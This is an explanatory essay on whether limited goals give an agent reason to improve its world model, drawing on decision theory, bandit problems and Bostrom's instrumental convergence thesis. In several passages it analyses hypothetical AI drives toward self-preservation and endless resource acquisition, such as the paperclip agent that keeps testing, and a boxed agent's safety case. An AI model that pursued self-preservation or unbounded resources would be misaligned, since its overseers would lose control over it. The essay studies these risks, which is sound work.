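# Do narrow, bounded and short-horizon goals give an agent reason to improve its world model?

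## What the claim says and the ways a goal can be limited

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses its actions based on what it observes. Its *world model* is whatever it uses to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. For example, a driver's world model includes a sense of how long a bus takes to stop, and a chess player's includes a sense of the likely reply to a move.

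AI researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds that they apply it to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A world model in this sense captures only the properties that matter for some purpose, as a model of the atmosphere captures only what a forecaster needs. It can be implicit in an agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations and its task into actions, so it need not be a separate component.

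In Zhu's notation, the goal also appears as a task $g$ in the agent's policy, but not in the environment's dynamics. The dynamics of an environment $e$ are $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)$, the probability of the next state given the present state and the agent's action. The policy is $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, the probability of an action given the task and the history $h_t$ of what the agent has seen and done so far. A lift, for example, works the same way regardless of who rides in it or why. A goal therefore cannot change which model is accurate, but it can change which parts of an accurate model are worth having and how many resources are worth using to get them.

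Accurate predictions help with almost any project, so knowledge is a standard example of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some means help with so many goals that many agents will pursue them. The best-known statement of this thesis is in *The Superintelligent Will* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). He paired it with a second thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If both are true, we can predict some of what an advanced agent will seek without knowing anything about its final goals. Bostrom's examples are survival, the preservation of its present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He credits two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro with opening the subject.

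Even a small goal seems to give an agent reason to preserve itself and learn about the world. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee would still have a reason to stay in working order. It would also need to know where the kitchen is. But learning takes time and effort, which may not be worthwhile for an agent with one cup to fetch, while an agent with an endless project can use what it learns again and again. The dispute is over whether agents have less reason to improve their knowledge as their goals become smaller.

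### Bostrom's argument about knowledge

Bostrom argues that improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, and that better decisions make it more likely to achieve its final goals, so many kinds of agent will have cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal. For similar reasons, they will value many kinds of information. He spends most of the section qualifying this argument.

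Knowledge is worth having only if it is useful to the agent. Bostrom's example is the Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable to someone with inconsistent probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain also at 60% will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for another worth a dollar if it does not. The two tickets cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1. Bostrom argues that not every agent has reason to make its beliefs consistent, because an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses all bets, loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of fixing it. More generally, if an agent knows that a piece of information will never affect any of its decisions, the information is worth nothing to it on the usual measure, which compares the expected result of deciding with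 the information and without it.

Useful knowledge isn't always worth acquiring, because learning takes time and effort, and storing and processing what is learned takes resources. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for expertise of its own. Some agents may even have goals that involve ignorance of certain facts, or may gain from ignorance in their dealings with others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion more formally. It treats information-gathering as a convergent goal because free information never leaves an agent with worse options. The agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. The paper concedes that information is almost never free, but defends the result as a useful idealisation.

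After these qualifications, Bostrom makes his strongest claim, which has two conditions. If an agent's final goals are "fairly unbounded", and if it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and so to shape the future according to its preferences, then better cognition could enormously increase its ability to achieve those goals. "At least in this special case", he writes, a rational agent would place a "very high" instrumental value on cognitive enhancement. "At least" means that the conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the passage leaves open how much an agent with modest goals would value better cognition. It doesn't show that such an agent would value it little, or that every intelligent agent will want to know everything. The first condition concerns the agent's goals and the second its position, so an agent with unbounded goals but no prospect of a decisive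 advantage also falls outside the special case.

### The sea squirt

Bostrom uses the sea squirt to illustrate how the drawbacks of intelligence can make less of it preferable. This marine animal swims as a larva, then cements itself to a rock for its adult life. Once attached, he writes, it has less need for complex information processing and digests part of its brain, the cerebral ganglion. He jokes that academics sometimes observe something similar in colleagues who get tenure. Dennett (1991) had already made the joke in *Consciousness Explained*, describing an animal that takes root, no longer needs its brain, and eats it.

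The biology supports about half of this. In *Ciona*, the best-studied sea squirt, the larva's nervous system does break down. Ryan, Lu and Meinertzhagen (2016), in *The CNS connectome of a tadpole larva of Ciona intestinalis*, counted 177 neurons and 6,618 synapses in the larva's central nervous system. Capitanio, Mercurio and colleagues (2026), in *Proteome analysis refines molecular processes underlying metamorphosis in the ascidian Ciona intestinalis*, put the count lower, at under 100 neurons, and report that most of them disappear at metamorphosis. They compared the proteins of swimming, settled and metamorphosing larvae and found 405 whose levels changed. Autophagy, by which cells break down and recycle their own components, was among the processes that stood out, so "digests" is a reasonable word for part of what happens.

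But the animal then builds another brain. Gigante, Piekarz and colleagues (2024), in *Specification and survival of post-metamorphic branchiomeric neurons in a non-vertebrate chordate*, describe the adult nervous system as entirely separate from the larval one, with some overlap in their development. They marked cells with a protein that ultraviolet light turns from green to red, and found that a few neurons that begin to develop in the larva survive into the adult, where they appear to help control the flow of water through the gills. Zeng, Gyoja and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial transcriptomics of Ciona adult brains reveals functional zonalization*, found that the adult brain, called the cerebral ganglion, has a cortex and a medulla with distinct patterns of gene activity. Earlier tracing of cell lineages had shown that it forms during metamorphosis from progenitor cells in the larval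 brain. *Eating your own brain* (2010), a biologist's blog post on the legend, quotes a review in which Mackie and Burighel say that adult brains are "an order of magnitude larger" than larval ones, and that adult behaviour is as well suited to a fixed life as larval behaviour is to swimming.

The adult ascidian *Ciona intestinalis* lives fixed in one place but still has a brain, called a ganglion. In *The nervous system of the adult ascidian Ciona intestinalis Type A*, Osugi, Sasakura and Satake (2017) traced nerves from the ganglion to the body muscles, the ovary and the siphons, through which the animal draws in and expels water. Biologists think this system regulates functions including feeding, excretion and reproduction, but not all of them depend on it from day to day. *Refining the Ciona intestinalis Model of Central Nervous System Regeneration* (Dahlberg, Auger and colleagues, 2009)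 reports that after experimenters remove the ganglion and the gland beside it, the animals look normal and keep filtering water and feeding, but no longer pull in the whole body when a siphon is touched. The missing parts grow back within about a month.

The old joke about the sea squirt is partly right, since an adult in a quiet tank can eat without its ganglion. But it is a misleading picture of what happens when a goal is reached. The larva has to find a place to settle, and it loses the machinery for doing so once it has settled. The adult has different problems and a larger brain for solving them. Natural selection shaped this whole sequence, and no larva weighs whether thinking is worth the effort. The sea squirt is therefore an example of what a shaping process produces rather than of what an agent has reason to seek.

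### Four ways to limit a goal

"Fairly unbounded" covers several properties, and a goal can have some of them without the others. Suppose first that a robot carries parcels from a depot to addresses in a town, and its goal is to deliver as many as possible, for ever. This is an *open-ended goal*, one with no ceiling and no end date. (Saying that the robot cares about parcels means only that parcels determine how it ranks its actions.) A map that saves the robot one minute a trip will do so on every future trip, so even a very laborious survey of the town could save more time than it takes.

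A goal is *narrow* if it concerns few features of the world or a single kind of task. With such a goal, the robot ranks its actions only by whether parcels reach doors, and is indifferent to flower beds and to the neighbours. It may still need to predict things outside its goal, such as roadworks, ice, a broken lift or a dog, because they can affect whether a parcel arrives. A narrow goal can also have no limit on how much the agent tries to achieve. Bostrom's stock examples are an agent that calculates decimals of pi indefinitely and one that makes as many paperclips as it can. Even if a goal concerns only a small region, the agent may use resources from outside it. Bostrom points out that an agent that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to build computers, and use the computers to work out better ways of running the planet.

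A *satiable goal* has a ceiling beyond which the agent gains nothing. Suppose the robot has twenty parcels to deliver each day and a twenty-first is worth nothing. A map that would raise its capacity from twenty to forty is useless if the robot was already certain to deliver twenty. If it delivers all twenty on only nine days in ten, a better map could still help on the tenth. A robot that has finished may also remain unsure that it has, and Bostrom argues that this could lead even an agent that wants just 32 paperclips to keep checking endlessly.

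An end date shortens the *goal horizon*, which is how far into the future an agent cares about outcomes. If the robot counts only parcels delivered before six this evening, a week-long survey cannot help it, but two minutes spent on the traffic report can. A *myopic agent* is the extreme case, but the term has two senses. Such an agent may weigh only the outcome of its current *episode*, a bounded stretch of interaction over which its reward accumulates. If the episode is a working day, the robot has good reason to study the map before it sets off. Or the agent may weigh only the outcome of its next action, in which case it has no reason to study the map, because the benefit arrives later. An agent that discounts gives later outcomes less weight, but never zero weight. Bostrom names a very high discount rate as one reason why a powerful agent might leave a technology undeveloped. He also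 observes that discounting shrinks future downsides along with future gains, so it need not ever halt an agent's expansion.

The remaining kind of limit restricts the agent's effort or means without changing its goal. For example, the robot may use only one battery charge, must keep to the pavement and may consult only its own cameras. Such limits can forbid the robot to gather information, or discourage it from doing so because exploring drains the battery it needs for the delivery. But a tight limit sometimes gives the robot more reason to learn the route beforehand. If it has only enough charge for one trip, one wrong turn would make the delivery fail, whereas a robot with more charge could turn round and try again.

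Most real instructions combine these limits. "Deliver these twenty parcels by six on one charge" contains all four, whereas "keep everyone in town content until noon" has a short horizon but a very broad scope. An argument that holds for one limit may fail for another, so we can conclude little from calling a goal "bounded" without knowing which limit is meant.

### Needing a model, seeking a better one, and getting one from training

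Three kinds of pressure can stand behind an agent's knowledge, and discussions of instrumental convergence easily run them together.

A good model may be *necessary for success*. If the streets change every day and customers insist on near-certain delivery, any policy that satisfies them must somehow contain knowledge of the streets. This requirement comes from the task and does not imply that the robot will try to learn anything. For example, a robot that leaves the factory with a perfect map needs the map but has no reason to improve it.

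An agent has *reason to seek* a better model when the improvement would help it by more than enough to justify the effort. A robot may need a map but lack this reason if drawing one would take more effort than the delivery is worth. It would then do best to guess or stay at the depot. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws a closely related distinction between two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain means would raise the chance of realising a goal, and the second is that many agents are likely to pursue those means. Bostrom connects them with the word "implying", but the second is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and will not always pursue one at the expense of the rest. The paper is about power, but the same difficulty arises for knowledge. For example, a robot that must also avoid blocking the pavement may leave a promising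 short cut unexplored.

Training may give an agent a world model even if the finished agent has no reason to seek one. If engineers train the robot on a million varied deliveries in simulation, its network may learn to predict traffic very well, though the robot itself never goes out of its way to explore a street. Zhu gives the example of large language models. Their basic training objective is to predict the next piece of text, and nobody designed it as a way to learn how environments behave. But the text is full of events, actions and consequences, so a system that predicts it well may acquire an implicit representation of the world that produced it.

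*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes BoMAI, a theoretical agent in a sealed box whose rewards depend only on what happens inside, so interfering with the outside world would gain it nothing. Any power it seeks should therefore stay within the box. But BoMAI has to learn its world model, and its ambitions are limited in this way only once the model is accurate enough to represent outside interference as useless. An agent with a tightly limited goal can therefore have a pressing need for accurate beliefs, and here the designers' safety case depends on that accuracy at least as much as the agent does.

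Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the claim. Theorems can show what an agent must know to succeed, but not whether it would use resources to learn more. Decision theory and the philosophical arguments about limited goals address whether an agent has reason to seek more knowledge. Learning theory addresses what behavior training rewards and therefore tends to produce. Experiments can record whether an agent seeks knowledge, but a trained agent may explore out of a habit from training that its present goal does not justify. This ambiguity is worse for deployed AI systems, because outside observers can only infer their goals. Tests of safety designs are most informative about knowledge-seeking when they change the goal and keep the rest of the training fixed.

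### Goal horizon and task horizon

The word "horizon" has a second use in AI. A system's *task horizon* is how long a task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for the same work. Task horizon measures ability, whereas the goal horizon concerns which outcomes count.

Suppose that a more capable robot can reorganise the whole depot, a job that would take a skilled person a week. Its task horizon is then at least a week. If it ranks its actions only by the state of the depot when the job is done, its goal horizon ends there, and nothing that happens afterwards gives it a reason to learn. Conversely, a weak system could have a goal about the next century but be unable to finish anything longer than a five-minute chore. Task horizon is measured by how long a skilled person would take, but goal horizon is measured in elapsed time, and a fast machine might finish the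 week's work in an hour.

Long tasks leave room for learning even within a short goal horizon. In Zhu's formal setting, an episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and the agent's objective is the sum of its rewards over them. The environment stays the same throughout, but the agent may not know at the start which environment it is in. Its record of past steps then helps it find out, even if it can fully observe the current state. If the robot discovers early in the job that one conveyor belt jams under heavy boxes, it can use that knowledge many times before the job ends. Longer tasks could therefore give an agent more reason to improve its world model, without any change in what it cares about after the task. That reason lasts only as long as the job, so the robot has no reason to learn something in the last minutes that would help only whoever reorganises the next depot.

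## What a better model is worth to an agent with a limited goal

Decision theory can put a number on how much reason an agent has to learn something. Suppose that an agent must choose one action $a$, that the result $U(a,s)$ also depends on an unknown state of the world $s$, and that the agent could first make an observation with possible outcomes $e_1, e_2, \dots$ The *value of information* of this observation, meaning the gain from deciding with it rather than without it, is then

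$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a E[U(a,s)\mid e_k]\;-\;\max_a E[U(a,s)].$$

The first term averages over the outcomes, with the agent picking the best action for each one. In the second term, the agent has to pick a single action without knowing the outcome.

Van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006), in *Value of Information*, a set of lecture notes on decision analysis, give the example of an investor who makes one choice between three investments. The profits depend on what the stock market does:

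| | Market rises (0.5) | Stays flat (0.3) | Falls (0.2) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk stock | 1,500 | 100 | −1,000 | 580 |
| Low-risk stock | 1,000 | 200 | −100 | 540 |
| Savings account | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Without more information, the investor should buy the high-risk stock, for an expected profit of 580. An investor who could first find out whether the market would rise would buy the stock if so and use the savings account if not, for an expected profit of 0.5 × 1,500 + 0.5 × 500 = 1,000. Perfect information is therefore worth 1,000 − 580 = 420. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures of this value, the increase in expected utility and the most the investor should pay for the information. For an investor who is indifferent to risk, both are 420.

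A tip about whether the market will rise would be worth 420, as much as the clairvoyant's full forecast, because the savings account is the best choice whether the market stays flat or falls. Once the investor has the tip, distinguishing a flat market from a falling one is worth nothing because it would change no decision. Similarly, a delivery robot gains nothing by distinguishing between two street conditions that call for the same route. A narrow goal often makes such distinctions useless, though the remaining ones can be very valuable.

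### Why the value is never negative

The standard proof that free information never has negative value comes from a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Torsell (2024) sets it out step by step in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Let $f(j,k)$ be the expected utility of action $j$ given that the observation has outcome $k$, multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The informed agent expects $\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)$ and the uninformed agent expects $\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$. In a table with a row for each action and a column for each outcome, the informed agent takes the largest entry in every column, while the uninformed agent must stay in one row. The informed agent's total therefore can't be smaller, and the two totals are equal only when a single action is best whatever the outcome.

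Good had several forerunners. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s, in a note published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. The logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared experiments across all decision problems. He used Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman's definition, under which one experiment is more informative than another if an agent can do at least as well with the first as with the second, whatever it stands to lose from its mistakes. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes Blackwell's own criterion, sufficiency, under which the first experiment is sufficient for the second if adding random noise to the first one's signal could produce the second one's. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent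 Comparisons of Experiments*, proved that the two criteria always agree, which others had shown only for experiments with a finite number of outcomes. For example, a weather forecast with random smudges on it is less informative than a clean copy, and no farmer or sailor could do better with the smudged one.

Blackwell's result supports the view that knowledge is useful for almost any goal, because a model that is better in this sense is at least as good for every goal. But the gain can be zero, and the result doesn't establish how large it is for any particular agent. The result also leaves many pairs of models unranked. For example, some agents would do better with a street map and no traffic reports, and others with traffic reports and no map.

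The proof of Good's theorem also assumes that making the observation doesn't affect the thing observed, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*. He gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier. A robot with one battery charge has the same problem if it can test the battery only by running it down. The proof also assumes that the agent expects to learn correctly from the evidence and then to act on what it has learned.

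The theorem also fails in some rival decision theories. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave behind a smaller, visible sum. Skyrms argues that an evidential decision theorist would turn down a free look inside, because it would take both after looking, and taking both is evidence that the box is empty. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that the theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities. Bostrom notes that the theorem also assumes other agents cannot see into this one. None of these exceptions depends on whether a goal is limited, so the theorem applies equally to agents with modest and ambitious goals. They differ in how much they gain from information,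 and in whether that gain outweighs the resources that learning takes.

### How close the agent is to its ceiling

Suppose an agent's goal is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the agent would succeed with probability $p$ if it acted now. No information can raise the probability of success above 1, so perfect information is worth at most $1-p$. An agent that is 99% sure of success can gain at most 0.01, while one that is 60% sure can gain up to 0.40. The true value may be well below this limit. For example, if a customer is away for a month, a delivery robot cannot complete the delivery even if it learns this in advance.

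The limit applies to the total gain from all improvements, so each improvement leaves less to gain from the next. Suppose three successive surveys of the town would raise the robot's chance of delivering its parcel from 0.60 to 0.90, then to 0.99, then to 0.999, and each survey uses resources worth 0.02 of the goal's value. The surveys add 0.30, 0.09 and 0.009, so the robot should do the first two and stop. If the third survey used no resources, its small gain would still favour doing it. An open-ended goal sets no fixed limit of this kind.

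A satiable goal therefore gives an agent little reason to learn only when the agent already expects to get nearly all of the goal's value. "Find a proof of this theorem" is a satiable goal, but an agent with a 5% chance of finding one could gain up to 95% of the goal's value from better information. Repetition also makes information more valuable. If the robot has the same daily quota for 1,000 days and a 99% chance of meeting it each day, it will miss about ten quotas. A survey that prevented all those failures would be worth making even if it took several days away from deliveries.

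The probability in this calculation is the agent's own estimate. If a robot is 99% sure that a route will work, but the route actually works only 60% of the time, the robot will calculate that perfect information is worth at most 0.01. An agent with a bad model may therefore see no reason to replace it. This can happen with any goal, but it is especially likely with a satiable one, because the agent will stop looking for information once it believes it is nearly certain to succeed.

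### How long the agent can use what it learns

Now suppose the robot's usual route earns 0.6 a turn, and there is also a tunnel it has never tried. The tunnel has a 0.2 probability of being open, in which case it earns 1 every turn. Otherwise it is blocked and always earns 0. The robot can find out which by trying the tunnel once.

The trip has an expected return of 0.2, which is 0.4 less than the usual route. If the tunnel turns out to be open, the robot gains 0.4 on each remaining turn, and the chance of this is 0.2, so each remaining turn adds 0.08 to the expected total. Over $T$ turns, trying the tunnel first therefore changes the expected total by

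$$-0.4 + 0.08\,(T-1).$$

Exploring loses reward if there are fewer than six turns, breaks even at six, and gains 7.52 at a hundred. The robot's beliefs and the rewards are the same in every case, so whether it should explore depends only on the horizon. If it should explore, it should do so on the first turn, because each turn of delay reduces its gain by 0.08.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem a *bandit problem*, after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. Each option is an arm with an unknown payout rate, and the agent learns about an arm only by pulling it. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle, who described the conflict in such problems as "information versus immediate payoff".

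The tunnel is an example of the simplest version, with one known arm and one unknown arm. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the solution that Bradt and colleagues found in 1956. They gave the unknown arm an index that depends only on the agent's beliefs about that arm and the number of turns left. The agent should pull the unknown arm as long as its index is higher than the known arm's payment. With $T$ turns left, the tunnel's index is $T/(T+4)$. With one turn left it is 0.20, the tunnel's expected payment. It rises to 0.60 with six turns left and 0.96 with a hundred, close to what the robot would earn per turn if it knew the tunnel was open.

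In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins solved the problem with any number of arms for an agent that has an endless future but discounts it. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 means that a reward one turn away counts for $\gamma$ times its size, a reward two turns away for $\gamma^2$ times, and so on. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) defines the *Gittins index* of an arm by comparing it with a safe arm that gives a known reward. The index is the reward from the safe arm that would leave the agent indifferent between the two at the start. Once the agent prefers the safe arm it never goes back, because it learns nothing more about the other one. Gittins proved that the agent does best by always pulling the arm with the highest index. Lattimore stresses that this proof needs geometric discounting, and that the rule only approximates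 the best policy when there is a fixed end date and several arms are unknown.

Published tables show how much patience raises the value of an unknown arm. Suppose each pull yields a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent considers every success rate equally likely. An agent that cares only about the next pull values the arm at its expected reward, 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.75, the arm's index is 0.6211, according to the glossary entry *Gittens Index* (2019), which reproduces part of Gittins's 1979 table. At 0.9 it is 0.7029, according to Weber. The tables list this starting belief as one win and one loss. Weber also compares two drugs at a discount factor of 0.9. The less tested drug has a lower expected success rate but a higher index, 0.5163 against 0.5156, so a doctor should try it next.

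*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) shows that when rewards are normally distributed, the index approaches the $\gamma$-quantile of the agent's beliefs about an arm's average reward as the agent becomes very patient. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent should treat an unknown arm as if its average reward were about the value it has only a 1% chance of exceeding. Lattimore finds that when the end date is fixed, the bonus for uncertainty grows slowly with the number of rounds left, roughly as the square root of their logarithm, and shrinks towards zero as the end approaches. The total value of learning grows faster with the number of rounds left, because the index measures value per round.

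### How much to learn

An agent with a longer horizon has reason to learn more, but not in proportion to the extra time. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) considers an agent with an enormous number of possible actions. Each action has a fixed reward, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and trying the action once reveals it. Searching for the best action would take almost all the agent's time, but settling for the first action with a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum takes $1/\varepsilon$ tries on average.

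The best margin depends on how patient the agent is. During the search it loses about half a point a turn compared with the best action, or about $1/(2\varepsilon)$ in total. Afterwards it loses $\varepsilon/2$ a turn on average. With a discount factor $\gamma$, an endless future counts for as much as $1/(1-\gamma)$ undiscounted turns, so this second loss comes to about $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. The sum of the two losses is smallest when $\varepsilon = \sqrt{1-\gamma}$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the future counts as 100 turns and the agent should try about 10 actions. At 0.9999, it counts as 10,000 turns and the agent should try about 100. In this problem, a horizon 100 times longer therefore justifies only ten times as much exploration.

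Russo and Van Roy compare this approach with Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best. With so many actions, Thompson sampling never stops trying new ones. At a discount factor of 0.99, its total loss is 50, while the loss from settling for a good-enough action is at most 10. Settling also requires less information. An agent needs about 20 bits to identify the best of a million actions, and this number grows without limit as actions are added. It needs fewer than 5 bits to identify the first action within 0.1 of the maximum, however many actions there are. *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) builds on this idea with agents that work out for themselves which good-enough action is worth learning about.

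The agent in this problem has an open-ended goal, so it would always prefer a better action. It settles for less only because searching takes time. Even an open-ended goal therefore doesn't give an agent reason to perfect its model, unless the agent is so patient that the time spent searching hardly matters to it.

### Paying now for a model that helps later

Some improvements have a cost at the start and then help a little every time. Suppose that a survey costs the robot 10 now and adds 1 to its results every turn, starting with the next turn. If the robot doesn't discount, the survey pays for itself once it has helped on more than 10 turns. If the robot discounts by a factor $\gamma$, then $n$ turns of benefit are worth

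$$\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^n=\frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^n)}{1-\gamma}.$$

| Discount factor | Worth now of an endless benefit of 1 a turn | Turns of benefit before the survey pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | no limit | 11 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 9 | never |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the robot should refuse the survey even though it will go on delivering parcels forever. The survey's future benefits are worth only 9, and the robot must give up 10 to get them. Waiting doesn't help, because the robot will face the same comparison every turn. A discount factor can therefore have the same effect as an end date on an agent's reason to invest, and a goal with no end date is not enough to make knowledge worth acquiring. But discounting rules out learning that requires a large initial loss before learning that requires a small one. The same robot should still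 try the tunnel. All the turns after the first are together worth 9 turns, so the expected gain is −0.4 + 0.08 × 9 = 0.32.

Knowledge can also go out of date. Suppose a robot doesn't discount at all, but the streets in its town change so quickly that the survey loses a tenth of its usefulness every turn. The benefits are then 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which approach a total of 10 but never reach it, so this robot has no reason to buy the survey either. The benefit can also grow, if learning one thing makes it easier to learn the next. If it starts at 1 and grows by 5% a turn forever, it is worth about 16 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, and the survey becomes worthwhile after 17 turns. But the benefit can keep growing only while the robot can still do better at its goal, and a robot with a daily quota soon reaches the point where it can't.

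### When several tasks share one model

A map that helps equally with two tasks every turn is worth twice as much as a map that helps with only one of them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot that refused the survey should buy it if two tasks each gain 1 a turn, because it then comes out ahead after 8 turns. With five tasks, it comes out ahead after 3. If eleven tasks are due on the next turn and each gains 1, a robot that doesn't discount should buy the survey even if nothing after that turn matters to it.

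Hosiasson's 1931 argument has a similar structure. She imagined someone who chooses one gamble from the same menu in each of many separate cases. As Torsell reconstructs the argument, she showed that the person's total expected gain is at least as large with more information. The total is the same whether the cases come one after another or all at once, provided that the information arrives before the choices and the person doesn't discount later gains.

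In general, if a better model adds $g$ to each task and the agent has $m$ tasks a turn for $n$ turns, the improvement is worth

$$g\,m\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^n).$$

If a goal has a ceiling, $g$ can't exceed the distance left to it. A narrow goal tends to reduce $m$, because fewer tasks draw on the same knowledge. For example, a street map helps with delivering parcels and collecting refuse, but not with weeding flower beds. But a robot that repeats one narrow task a million times may gain more from a better map than a robot that does a hundred different tasks once each.

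Only the tasks the agent cares about count in this sum. If a company runs ten thousand robots and each cares only about its own next parcel, no robot has reason to pay for a survey that would save each of them a few seconds. The company does, and may buy the survey and install the resulting map in all of them.

### What follows from a short horizon

In these examples, learning helped only a little each time, so it was worthwhile only if the agent used what it learned many times. A short horizon weakens the reason to learn in such cases. But suppose an agent must answer one hard question, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. It gets 100 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, and it cares about nothing afterwards. Guessing has an expected return of 50 and perfect information would guarantee 100, so the information is worth 50, half the maximum reward. This goal is narrow,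 its reward is capped, and it ends after one decision. An adviser who is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, would still be worth 30.

Discounting hardly changes this. If the agent pays for the information now and answers next turn, the information is still worth 45 at a discount factor of 0.9. The same agent would refuse to pay 10 for an improvement that adds 1 a turn forever. In the stock-market example, which also involved a single decision, perfect information was worth 420 to an investor who expected to make 580 without it.

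The agent must be able to learn before it makes the decision, and it must care about the decision's result when it chooses whether to learn. A myopic agent that considers only its next action would therefore not consult the adviser if consulting were a separate action.

A short horizon gives an agent less reason to acquire general knowledge that would help slightly on many later occasions, and no reason to explore options it will never have time to use. The agent can still have reason to learn about its current decision, just as someone who expects to defuse only one bomb in their life has reason to study the wiring. If the right choice is uncertain and a lot depends on it, the agent may have reason to spend nearly all its available time learning.

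## Whether a limit removes the reason to know more or only shrinks it

An agent close to its maximum utility still has a little to gain from better information, and Bostrom bases an argument on this. In footnote 18 of *The Superintelligent Will*, he imagines an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that they all meet the specification, and to correct any mistake. It could then run more batches of tests, each helping much less than the one before. As long as no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources to test with.

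Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that it made a mistake with its paperclips, and each independent test has a 90% chance of finding a mistake. The first test raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by about 0.09 and the third by about 0.009. The gain never reaches zero, because tests that can miss a mistake never make the agent certain that there isn't one.

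Bostrom uses the case to show that a modest goal can lead to unlimited resource acquisition, but each test the agent runs is also an attempt to learn something. At first the agent learns only about paperclips. Repeating a test stops helping once the most likely remaining mistake is in the test itself, such as a faulty camera. The agent then has reason to learn about cameras, and then about anything that could have misled it when it checked the cameras. In another footnote, Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might take seriously the possibility that it lives in a computer simulation. That question also bears on whether 32 paperclips exist.

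### What the paperclip argument assumes

The agent must be an expected-utility maximiser, which always takes the action with the best average result, even if its advantage is slight. Some proposed safety designs drop this assumption and have the agent accept a result that is good enough.

The agent will also eventually stop testing if each test has a fixed downside it cares about, however small. If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the paperclips for good, the agent should run four tests and stop, because a fifth would add slightly less than a millionth to its chance of success.

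Gallow (2024) argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that we can't assume very intelligent agents will have little reason to avoid learning, because that depends on what they want, and we don't know what they will want. The same point makes Bostrom's argument stronger when an agent has a single narrow goal. A person who has made 32 paperclips stops checking them because they also want to eat lunch, see friends and keep the electricity bill down. An agent that cares only about the paperclips wouldn't mind using a whole city's electricity to keep checking.

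Finally, the agent must have even less reason to do anything else, because it has almost no reason to run the tenth test. If it had a second goal, even one it hardly cared about, it would switch to that goal after a few tests. The argument therefore shows that a very weak reason can lead to endless activity, but not that the agent would give up anything it valued in order to know more.

An effective cap on effort stops this agent from checking, though a ceiling alone does not. If the agent may run only three tests, it runs three. The cap has to cover everything the agent sets in motion, since otherwise it could build a machine to run a thousand tests for it. A deadline also stops the checking. If the goal is to have 32 paperclips at noon, the agent has no reason to check them at one o'clock, because nothing it does then can change how many there were at noon.

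### Learning before a deadline

Before the deadline, the agent may still have a strong reason to learn quickly. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. He argues that it would be irrational for her to improve her own mind first, because that would only keep you waiting. This is right if the improvement takes longer than the time it saves. But Sia might need only a second to find out which shop is open, and that could save her a wasted trip.

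Suppose a job would take $W$ hours at the agent's present speed, and $t$ hours of learning would make the agent $k$ times as fast. Learning first gets the job done sooner if

$$t+\frac{W}{k}<W,\quad\text{or}\quad t<W\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right).$$

Learning to work twice as fast is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than half the time the job would have taken.

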